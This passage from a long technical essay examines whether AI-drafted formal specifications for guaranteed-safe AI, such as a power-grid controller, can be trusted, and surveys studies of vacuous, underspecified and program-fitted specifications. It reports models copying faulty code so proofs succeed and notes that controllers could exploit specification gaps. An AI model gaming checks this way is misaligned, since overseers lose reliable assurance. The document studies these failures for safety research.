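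People may also lose their familiarity with the assumptions. Chapar's developers could say which assumption the duplicated messages had violated because they had stated it themselves. The seL4 developers can list what their proofs leave out because they made those choices over years of work. If an AI drafted the model or specification, no person would remember making the choices or wondering whether they were safe. The AI could produce a list too, perhaps a longer one, but it would include only what the AI recognized as assumptions.

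Verification catches mistakes that the program and the specification don't share, and this protection may weaken too. If one AI writes both, or derives the specification from the code, the same misunderstanding can appear in each, and the proof will still succeed. Using different models might help less than hoped, because language models often make the same errors. Checking the specification against an independent source is better protection. Cryspen's formulas restate a public standard, so an outsider could establish that 832 should have been 0, but most of a power grid's world model would have no such standard to check against.

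Omissions are also likely to be more common in models of physical systems, such as power grids, than in models of software, whose rules people write. An engineer who models a grid by hand has to find out how home solar panels behave before writing the equations for them, and may learn that the panels disconnect when the grid's frequency dips. A reviewer who receives finished equations from an AI has less reason to investigate how the panels behave.

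## How faithfully AI systems turn intentions into formal specifications

Outsiders could find the wrong formulas in Cryspen's specification because a published standard gave the right ones. Most specifications start from something less precise, such as a sentence about what somebody wants. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term for automatically translating such wishes into specifications that a machine can check. The specification may be a single test, which pairs an input with its expected output, or a logical contract that covers every possible input. A contract usually has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs.

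Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove the duplicates from a list of whole numbers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader would expect [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another would expect [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. Each reading has an exact postcondition, and a verifier can prove that a program meets whichever one it is given. But the request fits both, so comparing it with a postcondition can't establish which reading the user had in mind. Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source of reliable answers.

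People can misjudge formulas too. In another of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it because it doesn't require the result to include all the shared elements.

People can judge concrete cases more easily than formal specifications. The tool TiCoder finds inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, then shows the user a proposed output to confirm or reject. In a study, 15 professional developers correctly evaluated 84 percent of AI-written code with the tool and 40 percent without it.

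### How often verified specifications are faithful

A specification is faithful if it captures what its authors meant. Since no program can check this directly, researchers measure faithfulness on tasks whose right answers they already know.

A verifier's approval is weak evidence that a specification captures what was intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a specification for sorting a list that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list passes. The paper's benchmark includes 182 examples in which the specification and the plain-language requirement are deliberately mismatched. They are written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the verifier accepts all of them.

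*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems produce such mismatches without anyone planting them. Five language models, working in four setups, wrote specifications and proofs for 762 tasks in Verus, a verifier for Rust. Verus accepted 7,134 of the 13,716 results. The researchers then checked nearly all of the accepted results by looking for specifications that any program would meet, testing each specification on sample inputs and outputs, and trying to prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

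Only 42 percent of the specifications passed all three checks. About 24 percent had a definite fault, such as a counterexample. Most of the rest were undecided, since failing to prove two specifications equivalent does not show that they differ. One faulty specification was for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. It required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection, so for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

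Some reference answers were also wrong. Reviewers examined 61 suspicious references and found probable defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array, though all 11 accepted AI-written specifications for that task did. Many of the tasks came from a benchmark whose creators, including Tegmark, had audited it by hand. According to Amster and colleagues, the creators judged about a tenth of its specifications too weak and another sixth poorly translated.

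Low scores can also reflect the method of measurement. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked six models to specify 164 short programming exercises in Rocq, a proof assistant. Each model saw the description and a correct program. A specification counted only if an AI prover could show that it accepted every correct example and could not show that it accepted a wrong one. Scores ranged from 1 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But the same prover could confirm all the correct examples for only 30 percent of specifications written by human experts. The best model was therefore close to the experts on this measure, and the prover's limits lowered both scores.

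Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, largely avoided this difficulty by turning specifications into programs and running them. They used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors design inputs to make each other's solutions fail. A specification succeeded only if it gave the right verdict on every test, including those inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 78 percent of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 58 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51 percent. Three models with downloadable weights succeeded on between 21 and 26 percent.

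### Specifications fitted to a faulty program

In most of these studies, any program the AI saw was correct. But verification is most useful when the program may be wrong, and an AI that reads a faulty program before writing the specification can mistake the fault for intended behavior.

Suppose the requirement is to count the readings in which a grid's frequency lies outside the band from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz. A programmer forgets the lower limit, so the program counts only readings above 50.5. Given readings of 49.2, 50.0 and 50.7, it returns 1 instead of 2. An AI that receives the requirement and the program might write any of these postconditions:

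| Type | Postcondition | Faulty program | Corrected program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The result is the number of readings below 49.5 or above 50.5 | Fails | Passes |
| Underspecified | The result is between zero and the number of readings | Passes | Passes |
| Fitted to the program | The result is the number of readings above 50.5 | Passes | Fails |

If the specification is faithful, the proof fails and exposes the bug. An underspecified one rules out some bad behavior but still allows behavior its writers would reject. A specification fitted to the buggy program is worse, because it makes the bug a requirement. If an engineer later fixes the program, the verifier will report an error, and the quickest way to clear it is to put the bug back.

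Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how often models write specifications that match the stated requirements. They collected 1,403 short C programs that people wrote for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave each program and its requirement to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro, with extended reasoning switched off and no hint about whether the program was correct. The models wrote specifications, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that the programs met them. For each model, only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a specification that was both valid and, as far as the researchers could tell, faithful.

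Most of the other specifications contained syntax errors or failed to verify, so they would not have certified a faulty program. But in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, the verifier approved one of them. From test runs, the researchers classed 111 of these as fitted to the program and 74 as too weak. These labels are approximate, but people who read a sample of 150 specifications found a similar split, with 48 fitted and 27 too weak.

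Faulty programs received 40 percent of all approvals despite the 7 percent error rate, because the verifier also approved few correct programs, only 277 in 1,500 attempts. For GPT-5.5 alone, faulty programs received 21 percent of approvals. They made up 64 percent of this collection, and both shares would be lower in a collection with a smaller proportion of them.

A proof adds little assurance when the specification is the least reliable part, and reasoning in plain language without a proof worked better. The researchers had the model describe step by step what a program does and then judge whether it meets the requirement. On a subset with the same proportion of faulty programs, GPT-5.5 approved 88 percent of the correct programs and 6 percent of the faulty ones, so about 12 percent of the programs it approved were faulty.

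Models may copy the program partly because copying makes verification easier. GPT-5.5's specifications for correct programs verified 37 percent of the time when it saw only the program, and 25 percent when it also saw the requirement. One task was to count the cells in a diamond shape that grows layer by layer. When GPT-5.5 also saw the requirement, it defined the count layer by layer, and the automatic prover could not show that this definition matched the program's formula. When it saw only the program, it copied the formula, 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1, and the proof succeeded immediately. A training process that rewards successful verification would therefore reward copying, even when the program is wrong.

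Repeatedly revising a specification may also make it less faithful. Wang, Chen and colleagues had the models work out the requirement's meaning before writing the specification, then revise the specification using the verifier's feedback. Across the three models, the share of faulty programs for which they wrote a faithful specification rose from 25 to 29 percent. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse, possibly because later revisions moved its specifications toward the faulty code.

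Hiding the program from the AI would prevent the AI from copying it, but specifications written this way for correct programs verified only 9 percent of the time, because the verifier also needs details about the program's loops and memory. One compromise would be to finalize the postcondition before showing the AI the program, then let it add only those details.

### When AI writes both the program and the specification

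People wrote the faulty programs in that study. An AI that writes both the program and the specification may make the same mistake in both, but it does not always do so. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct program for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification.

As with theorem statements, a failed proof will reveal a specification that is too strict, but not one that is too weak. The gap in a weak specification remains when another program is verified against it. In guaranteed-safe AI, that program may be a controller trained to satisfy the specification in the easiest way possible.

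The gatekeeper workflow offers some protection because the drafting AI writes the specification before the controller exists, so it cannot copy the specification from the controller. The danger is greater with software already in use. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as one application, replacing old, insecure software with verified versions, with AI inferring the intended function from the old code. If the AI mistakes a flaw for a feature, the replacement could keep the flaw and still have a proof certificate. The proposal also has the AI work out the specification with the people who depend on the software, who might notice the mistake if they are asked about that feature.

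### Breaking a requirement into testable parts

An AI can also write better specifications if it works on one small requirement at a time. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, describe VeriSpecGen, a system that does this in Lean. Given the task of finding the most frequent element in a list, it produces three requirements: the list must not be empty, no other element may occur more often than the result, and a stated rule must settle ties.

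VeriSpecGen then writes tests for each requirement and records which requirement each test checks. In this example, the draft specification wrongly accepted 2 as the answer for the list [1, 2], where the two numbers are tied. The record linked the failed test to the rule for ties, so the AI rewrote that clause and left the others alone. Once a draft passes every test, the AI looks for new cases that might break it.

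On the VERINA benchmark, which judges specifications with tests hidden from the system, this method raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 59 to 87 percent. The model reached 72 percent when it only reviewed and revised its own work, and 74 percent with tests but no breakdown into requirements. The breakdown mattered even more for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its score fell from 29 to 21 percent with tests alone but rose to 50 percent with the full method.

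However, another AI-written program produced the expected answers for the tests. If that program is based on a misreading of the requirement, its answers can introduce the same misreading into a faithful specification. The method also tests only the requirements that the AI has listed. For a power grid, the AI might list the frequency band, cost and equipment limits and write excellent tests for all of them, but none of those tests would reveal that the controller could cut off a hospital.

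### Which errors stronger models avoid

Stronger models make far fewer syntax errors. In the Rocq study, GPT-4o wrote valid specifications for 15 percent of the exercises and Gemini 3 Pro Preview for 78 percent. This makes the models more useful but improves safety only slightly, because the proof assistant already rejects invalid specifications.

They also seem to write fewer specifications that are too weak. In the study of faulty C programs, the number of weak specifications that let a faulty program through fell from 35 with GPT-5.4-mini to 6 with GPT-5.5. The number fitted to the program fell less, from 48 to 27. If this pattern holds for other models, specifications fitted to the program will account for a growing share of the remaining errors. The counts are small, though, and the researchers could not classify 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications, many of which were too elaborate for their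 tests. Its share of faithful specifications, 26 percent, may therefore be an underestimate.

A model can get more specifications past the verifier without writing better ones. In *VerusEval*, the verifier accepted 24 percentage points more of DeepSeek-Reasoner's work than of Llama 4 Maverick's on the tasks that the researchers could compare, but DeepSeek-Reasoner's specifications were no more likely to be equivalent to the references.

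None of these studies used GPT-6 or its successors to write specifications, and these models would probably score higher. More capable models may well solve most of these benchmarks soon, because the requirements are clear and feedback is plentiful.

### What short programs with known answers cannot show

The benchmarks mostly use single functions with detailed requirements. A specification for a power grid would have many more parts. If the errors were independent, an AI that got each of 20 parts right 87 percent of the time would get all 20 right only about 6 percent of the time.

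There is less evidence about whole systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 25 models with downloadable weights on TLA+, a language for describing systems whose parts run at the same time. Only 8.6 percent of the specifications passed an automatic check with the best of four prompting methods. None passed with the other three, but the causes included missing modules and directory conflicts, so those failures may be due as much to the test setup as to the models.

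Specifying harm differs from these tasks in a more basic way, because it has no reference answer. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the recipient, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

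Researchers could still build a useful benchmark from clear cases, such as cutting off a hospital, and check whether an AI's definition of harm covers them. But a definition could cover every case in the benchmark and still fail in a situation nobody thought to include. A high score on contest problems shows that an AI can formalize a fully stated intention, but not that it will find considerations everyone forgot to mention.

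### The reply from narrow uses and system-level properties

Proponents respond that many valuable guarantees do not require defining harm. They cite narrow products, such as DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and safety properties of whole systems, which may be easier to state than the correct behavior of each part.

This idea comes from earlier work on verifying machine learning. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) trace the main difficulties to the inputs that formal verification needs, including a precise property to verify. For a component that recognizes objects in camera images, *VERIFAI* (2019) calls writing such a property "extremely difficult, if not impossible", because nobody can define mathematically which patterns of pixels show a pedestrian. An engineer can still require that a car that uses the component never hit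 a pedestrian, so the paper's toolkit tests the component inside a simulated car and judges it by what the car does.

Physical safety requirements are often easy to specify formally. A collision has a workable definition in terms of positions and speeds, and a power grid's frequency band is just as easy to write down. An AI drafting such a specification has few ways to get it wrong, and a human could write it instead.

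However, part of the difficulty moves into the world model. To prove that the car never hits a pedestrian, a verifier needs a model of which images the camera will produce and how often the recognition component will misread them. The toolkit's developers acknowledge that realistic models of the surroundings are very hard to create.

The reply also doesn't establish that a list of properties is complete. The frequency band is a property of the whole grid, but it doesn't cover the hospital. The broader applications that Dalrymple and colleagues describe depend even more on what the list includes. Their example specification for an AI that designs climate interventions requires a stable climate and a healthy ecosystem, but someone would still have to decide what counts as healthy and for which species.

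They expect AI to help with this too, for instance by generating cases in which two draft specifications disagree. Like TiCoder's questions, such cases would let people judge outcomes instead of formulas. If one draft protected hospitals and the other did not, the AI could show people a blackout at a hospital and ask whether it was acceptable. If neither draft mentioned hospitals, the question would not come up.

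## Detecting vacuous and underspecified specifications

Software can often detect when part of a specification is vacuous, meaning that it has no effect, but it can't determine whether the specification means what its writers intended. A proof can succeed even when part of the specification is vacuous. In January 2022, Notional Finance found a flaw that allowed double spending in one of its smart contracts (programs that handle money on a blockchain). Manual inspection had missed the flaw, and the contract had a formal proof. According to *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the proof succeeded because part of the specification was vacuous.

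### Two faults and how they differ

A vacuous specification holds for a trivial reason. Consider this rule for a grid controller, where shedding load means disconnecting some customers to reduce demand:

Whenever the grid signals a fault, the controller eventually sheds load.

Suppose the world model signals a fault only when the frequency falls below 49 hertz, but another assumption in the same model keeps the frequency above 49.2. No fault signal can occur, so the rule holds for every controller, including one that cannot disconnect anybody. Hardware engineers call this antecedent failure, because the antecedent, the "whenever" part of the rule, is never true.

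An underspecified specification excludes some bad behavior but not all of it. For example, a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order accepts an empty list for any input. It isn't vacuous, because it rejects the output [7, 2]. Goldweber and colleagues repair it by also requiring the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring the output to equal the input would be too strict, because no program could then meet the specification on an unsorted list.

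Let *S* be the set of input–output pairs that the specification accepts and *R* the set its authors would accept. The specification is too weak if *S* contains a pair outside *R*, such as the input [6, 1] with an empty output. Detecting this requires some information about *R*, which somebody must first write down. Vacuity is much easier to detect automatically because the check requires only the specification and the world model.

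A specification can be too weak in one place and too strong in another. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an AI-written example that a verifier accepted without errors. The function is meant to swap the case of a letter and leave other characters alone. For a lowercase letter, the specification requires only that the result be some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Z" would pass. For a capital letter, it allows any result. It is also too strong, because it excludes valid inputs such as "+".

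### The classical vacuity test

Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM published an automatic test for vacuity in 1997, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi soon extended it to a wider class of formulas. The test takes a formula that the verifier has already proved. It replaces one part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and runs the verifier again. If the harder formula still holds, the replaced part made no difference, so the original formula holds vacuously.

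Which replacement is harder depends on where the part stands. A rule of the form "if A, then B" becomes harder to satisfy when A is true more often or B is true less often, so the test replaces A with true and B with false. In the notation that verifiers use, the grid rule is G(fault → F shed), where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". The rule has two basic parts to test:

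| Replacement | Harder formula | Meaning | What it reveals if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "shed" with false | G(fault → F false), or G(not fault) | The grid never signals a fault | The rule never applies |
| "fault" with true | G(true → F shed), or G(F shed) | The controller sheds load again and again, forever | The fault signal makes no difference |

The first of these formulas holds in the flawed world model, which exposes the mistake. The second would expose a controller that satisfies the original rule by disconnecting customers on a fixed schedule, without using the fault signal.

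Once an engineer has corrected the model and chosen a sensible controller, both harder formulas should fail. When the first one fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which is a run in which the grid signals a fault. Since the original rule still holds, the controller sheds load later in that run. Beer's team called such a run an interesting witness, and an engineer can read it to see how the rule applies in a concrete case.

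Beer's team also reported that, in its experience, about 20 percent of formulas passed trivially in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a trivial pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. The figure comes from one group's work with hand-written formulas in the 1990s. It is good evidence that experts often make this mistake, but we can't use it to predict how often an AI would make it when drafting specifications.

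Shoham Ben-David, who worked on the 1997 test, later acknowledged with Kupferman in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users see some vacuity results as meaningless. For example, a rule about undersea cables would hold vacuously on a grid that has none, and no one would need to fix the rule. A backup rule might also never trigger because another safeguard always acts first, as intended.

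The test requires roughly one extra verifier run for each basic part of the formula. This is practical when the verifier can search every state of the model and return a definite answer. The test is more difficult to apply when an AI has to search for each proof, because failing to prove the harder formula doesn't show that the formula is false.

Another difficulty is that the specification comes before the controller in the gatekeeper workflow, and *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* points out that it is unclear how to define vacuity for formulas without a system that is meant to satisfy them. Engineers could still use the verifier to check whether the world model permits a fault signal under any controller at all, which would catch the mistake about 49 hertz before training begins.

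The classical test fails to flag the sorting specification because every part of "each number is at most the next one" affects whether a list passes.

### Assumptions that cannot all be true

If a specification's assumptions contradict each other, no situation meets them all, so a verifier can prove any conclusion from them. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues use the Verus verifier to try to prove two statements about every specification: that no input can meet its precondition, and that every output meets its postcondition. Proving either statement reveals a defect, but failing to prove it doesn't rule that defect out.

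If one recorded day on the real grid meets all of the world model's assumptions, the assumptions don't contradict each other. If the day violates an assumption, that assumption is wrong. This check takes little effort, but consistent assumptions can still be far too narrow. A model that assumes mild weather would pass the check on a day in May but omit the winter evenings when the grid is under most strain.

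*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) ran automatic vacuity and counterexample checkers on collections of Lean problems, and concluded that finding many of the defects still requires an understanding of meaning that such tools lack.

### Checks that only read the text

Some faults can be found without running a verifier. *IronSpec* includes a sanity checker of about 300 lines that gives its strongest warning if a specification's postconditions ignore the input entirely or place no limit on the output. It gives milder warnings if they cover only part of the input or output. The incomplete sorting specification gets the strongest warning because it never mentions the input list.

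Goldweber and colleagues ran the checker on six open-source verified projects and found five bugs in the specifications of three of them. One project was an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Its specification for encrypting a message constrained only some fields of the result, so a program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have satisfied it. The programs appeared correct in all five cases. Only one bug triggered the strongest warning, and a person had to investigate the other four, which took less than an hour each.

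An AI can also get a program verified without specifying what the program's results should be. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, using an earlier system's prompts. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the 1,640 programs written for a set of short coding tasks. But 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved little more than that their code was well-formed and would finish running.

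The team's proposed check takes less than a hundredth of a second. It requires at least one postcondition that uses a definition from a separate specification file. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs passed, but this figure may understate their quality, because the earlier system's prompts gave the AI examples of tests to run later instead of postconditions, and the AI followed those examples. The team also warns that a meaningful postcondition written directly into the program fails the check, while a named definition that is always true passes it.

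Vempaty's team also built a system that enforces the check, and every component it released passed. On two sets of tasks in Rust, 11.5 and 14.8 percent of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. The team illustrates how this can happen with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its postcondition uses a named definition that requires only that the result not be negative, so returning 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it. Some of the test failures may have other causes, such as errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

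### Mutating the specification or the program

The classical test strengthens a formula as far as possible, one part at a time. Mutation testing makes smaller changes, such as replacing "at most" with "less than". *IronSpec* generates many altered versions of a specification and discards any that are vacuous or no stronger than the original. It then reruns the program's proof with each remaining version. If the proof still succeeds, the program does more than its specification requires, and a person has to decide whether the extra behavior matters.

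The specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, would have accepted a server that answered every request with an error. Researchers found this gap within one to two hours of first looking at the code. The developers of daisy-nfsd said they already knew about it.

Across all tests, 61 altered specifications survived, and the researchers judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Small specifications took seconds to test. For the two largest systems, each run took between 80 minutes and a little over three hours on a cluster of 21 servers, because the proofs themselves were slow.

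The technique can also expose faults in the model of a system's surroundings. QBFT is a protocol that lets computers agree on the contents of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Some altered versions of its attacker model passed verification even though they left the attackers with almost nothing to do, so the researchers wrote small proofs about particular attacks and found three errors. One denied attackers an ability they should have had, and the other two let messages carry signed approvals that nobody had given. The errors had canceled each other out, so when the researchers removed only the restriction on attackers, the safety proof failed and they could construct a violation. An AI that drafts both a world model and a specification could make errors that offset each other in the same way, and a successful proof would not reveal them.

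Mutating the specification works only if the program is better than the specification requires. If both omit the same thing, no altered version survives and the tool reports nothing. This is a serious weakness for guaranteed-safe AI because a controller trained to satisfy its specification using as few resources as possible will do little beyond what the specification requires. The test may therefore report the fewest problems when the specification is weakest. Engineers could reduce the problem by testing against a controller built for other reasons, such as the one already running the grid.

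The alternative is to break the program deliberately and check whether it still satisfies the specification. On the grid, an engineer could delete the instruction that sheds load and check that the proof fails. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) used this idea to grade assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs. A useful assertion holds in the correct program and fails in versions with a one-line bug. An assertion that a list's length is zero or more holds in both, so it can't detect the bugs.

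About 90 percent of the assertions written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the largest model tested, were valid code. The assertions scored 63 percent for holding in correct programs and only 26 percent for rejecting faulty ones. The model is old and small by current standards, so newer ones may do much better, but the same grading method would still apply. That method requires a program known to be correct, and its one-line bugs are a poor substitute for a whole concern that the program never addressed.

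### Testing with right and wrong answers

A specification should accept good examples and reject bad ones, and the bad examples are more useful for finding specifications that are too weak. GPT-5.3-Codex would have succeeded on 77 percent of Agarwal and colleagues' contest problems if the tests had checked only whether specifications accept valid inputs and correct outputs. It succeeded on 58 percent when the tests also included inputs and outputs that a specification should reject.

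One of their examples is a request to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from zero, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification that requires only that the position contain a 20 also accepts positions 2 and 3. Testing the specification on correct answers can't reveal this flaw, because it accepts all of them.

The researchers also compared running a specification with asking an AI to judge it. GPT-5.3-Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed at least one test, and it approved 49 of them, or 26 percent. The comparison somewhat favors testing because it leaves out any faults that a judge would notice and the tests would miss. The model was also judging its own work, which makes it more likely to overlook faults it had missed while writing. Even so, the result is a strong reason to run specifications wherever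 possible, because a failed test provides a concrete case that anyone can check.

Bad examples are harder to obtain than good ones. Agarwal's team took many of theirs from people who had competed to break each other's programs, partly because language models struggle to find the flaw in an almost correct program. Few other fields have such a source, although the independent teams that ARIA plans for its cybersecurity projects could create one.

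Software can also produce bad examples by altering good ones. The system in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) takes a correct output and changes a number slightly, flips a true to a false, or adds or deletes a list element. If the specification accepts the altered output, it is probably too weak. This test caught two of seven faulty AI-written specifications that an AI judge had approved. It also found problems in reference specifications that other researchers had published as correct answers. Running on a laptop, it found 13 in the VERINA benchmark in nine minutes. Comparing specifications with the help of the AI prover Aristotle took about eight hours and brought the total to 16.

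But the method assumes that each input has only one correct output. This is true of sorting, whereas a grid controller may have hundreds of acceptable responses to the same fault. A response that differs from the example may still be correct, so someone would have to label which other responses are acceptable.

Passing a set of examples is also limited evidence that a specification is correct. In *VerusEval*, the researchers could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63 percent of the specifications that had passed the tests on sample inputs and outputs. A correct program doesn't imply a good specification either. Of 1,316 programs from Vempaty's system that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests, only 535 also passed a set of checks that includes running the postcondition on right and wrong outputs.

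### Comparing independent drafts

When there are no examples to test a specification against, comparing it with a second draft can supply them. Two AI systems formalize the same request separately, and a solver searches for a case that one draft accepts and the other rejects. If one sorting specification requires the output to have the same elements as the input and the other does not, the solver might return the input [3, 1] with an empty output for a person to judge. If the solver proves that no such case exists, the drafts are equivalent.

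Amazon uses a version of this in the automated reasoning checks it sells for chatbots. Several language models translate the same sentence into logic, and the service treats disagreement among them as a sign that the sentence is ambiguous. Its customers write rules about matters such as refunds and leave, which are fairly easy for a solver to handle. Comparing two large specifications for a power grid could be much harder, and two drafts built on different world models might not share enough terms to be compared at all.

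A related approach compares what different builders produce from the same specification. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) studied 72 programming tasks at Meta. They had an AI agent rebuild each program from a plain-language specification, without seeing the original, and checked whether the two programs behaved alike. In one example, a rebuild from a detailed specification met all 12 conditions they checked, but a rebuild from the developer's own summary met only 3. The summary hadn't distinguished a failure to read a record from a failure to delete one, so the agent working from it treated them as the same.

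A GS AI project could do something similar by training two controllers separately against the same specification and comparing their behavior inside the world model. Wherever they behave differently, the specification leaves a choice open, and people can decide whether they intended that. Training a second controller may be expensive.

All of these comparisons provide weaker evidence when the drafts or builders make the same mistakes, as language models often do. A builder may also fill a gap in the specification with the obvious default every time, so the comparisons never reveal it.

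### Harms that nothing mentions

The toy grid specification passes all of these tests even though it permits cutting power to a hospital. The world model allows the frequency to leave the required band, so the requirement isn't vacuous. Narrowing the band makes the proof fail for a controller that uses the full original band. The specification accepts recordings of normal days and rejects recordings of blackouts. Two AI systems with the same instructions would probably write equivalent drafts.

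Each test compares the specification with something else, such as a program, a list of examples or another draft, and can reveal an omission only if that other item contains what the specification lacks. An engineer who included the hospital among the examples would find the gap immediately, but an engineer who thought of the hospital would probably have put it in the specification too.

The world model may offer a better chance. If it has a variable for each district's electricity supply, a check like the one in *IronSpec* could warn that the specification never mentions those variables. The warning would not show that a hospital depends on one of them, and it would appear among warnings about thousands of other variables that the specification rightly omits. With the toy model, the check couldn't give even this warning, because the model tracks only total demand. A district that has lost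 power looks the same in it as one where people have switched off their lights.

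## Whether a specification inherits the values of the AI that drafted it

A reviewer who notices that a power grid's specification ignores a hospital still has to decide how far to protect the hospital. During a shortage, keeping its power on leaves less for others, and measurements of the grid can't determine who should get less. A specification contains many such choices, sometimes expressed in a single symbol. If an AI drafts it and people approve most of the draft unchanged, the system will be verified against the AI's choices.

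Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI, the specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally set by collective deliberation.

### The value judgments inside one formula

The example specification from the 2024 thesis, written out with the set of people it covers, is:

P( some person *v* in *V* is Harmed in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

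The term "Harmed" determines which harms count. In the revised edition of the thesis, Dalrymple uses "Injured" as the example of such a term instead. A patient whose ventilator stops would count under either term, but a shopkeeper whose frozen stock thaws would count only under the broader "Harmed", if at all.

*V* determines whose interests count. A drafting AI might fill it from the electricity suppliers' customer records, a natural source. A care home with 60 residents would then count as one customer, and people overseas who receive power from the grid by cable would be left out.

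Someone must also choose the period that the 10⁻⁴ limit covers. If it is a day, the formula allows about one harmful event in 27 years, and if it is an hour, about one in 14 months. The period also determines which harms can appear, since a model that simulates one day can't show a lung disease that takes ten years to develop. Regulators in other industries can treat large accidents more strictly than small ones by using what Dalrymple and colleagues call a societal risk curve, which sets a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size, but someone has to choose the curve too.

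The formula does not let benefits make up for harm. A controller that spares thousands of people a blackout still fails if it too often harms one person who would otherwise have been fine. People would be divided over this rule. The thesis leaves stakeholders to weigh benefits against risks later, when they decide whether to deploy the system.

An AI can settle all of these points without having bad values, just by filling in what seems normal. ARIA (2024) warns that language models trained on internet text may bring in systemic biases, and that by default the resulting model will encode and amplify them. It adds that this can be hard to notice even in a fully transparent model, and can happen through the model's structure as well as its numbers. ARIA therefore preferred applications where it had no reason to expect such bias, or where the team had a plan to counter it.

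### Two baselines that permit different actions

The formula counts a harm only if it would not have happened in the comparison run, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Ammann still uses doing nothing as the example in the 2026 thesis, but an equally reasonable draft would compare the AI with the human operators who run the grid today:

P( some person *v* in *V* is Harmed in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed in WorldModel(CurrentOperators, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

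Suppose that on one day in 500 a power station fails and leaves a shortage. If nobody acts, the whole grid goes down and patients in the hospital die. Today's operators would start diesel generators next to a housing estate. The hospital would keep its power, but the fumes would cause a serious asthma attack in a resident whom a blackout would not have harmed.

| What the AI does in a shortage | Compared with doing nothing | Compared with today's operators |
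|---|---|---|
| Cuts off the hospital's district | Permitted, since a blackout would have harmed the same patients | Forbidden |
| Starts the diesel generators | Forbidden, since the resident would have been fine | Permitted, since the operators would have done the same |
| Nothing | Permitted | Forbidden |

Each "forbidden" action has a 1 in 500 chance per day of harming someone, which is 20 times the limit. The two drafts differ in one term but give different results for all three actions. A verifier would handle either draft correctly, and neither is vacuous.

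The last row bears on paralysis, in which the AI system does nothing. In an online comment, Dalrymple called this the most likely way for the approach to fail. A paralyzed controller has a perfect safety record if the baseline is doing nothing, but it fails if the baseline is today's operators.

The revised thesis points to two bodies of work that could replace the simple comparison, and each has its own baseline. The first is a causal definition of harm that Joseph Halpern, a co-author of the GS AI paper, developed with Sander Beckers and Hana Chockler. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being, which someone has to set, and a different action would have led to something better. The second is a decision rule based on regret, the gap between an outcome and the best one available. Under that rule, a controller's failure to help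 counts against it, whereas the thesis formula ignores such failures.

### When "harmed" is a trained network

A drafting AI could avoid defining harm by training a network to recognize it. At level 4 of the scale for specifications, somebody labels a collection of simulated situations as harmful or harmless and trains a network *N* to reproduce the labels. The developers then freeze *N*, and the verifier treats it as part of the formula. The proof establishes that *N* will rarely output "harmed" while the controller runs. Actual harm can be more frequent, because *N* can miss it:

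P(harm) ≤ P(*N* outputs "harmed") + P(harm occurs and *N* misses it)

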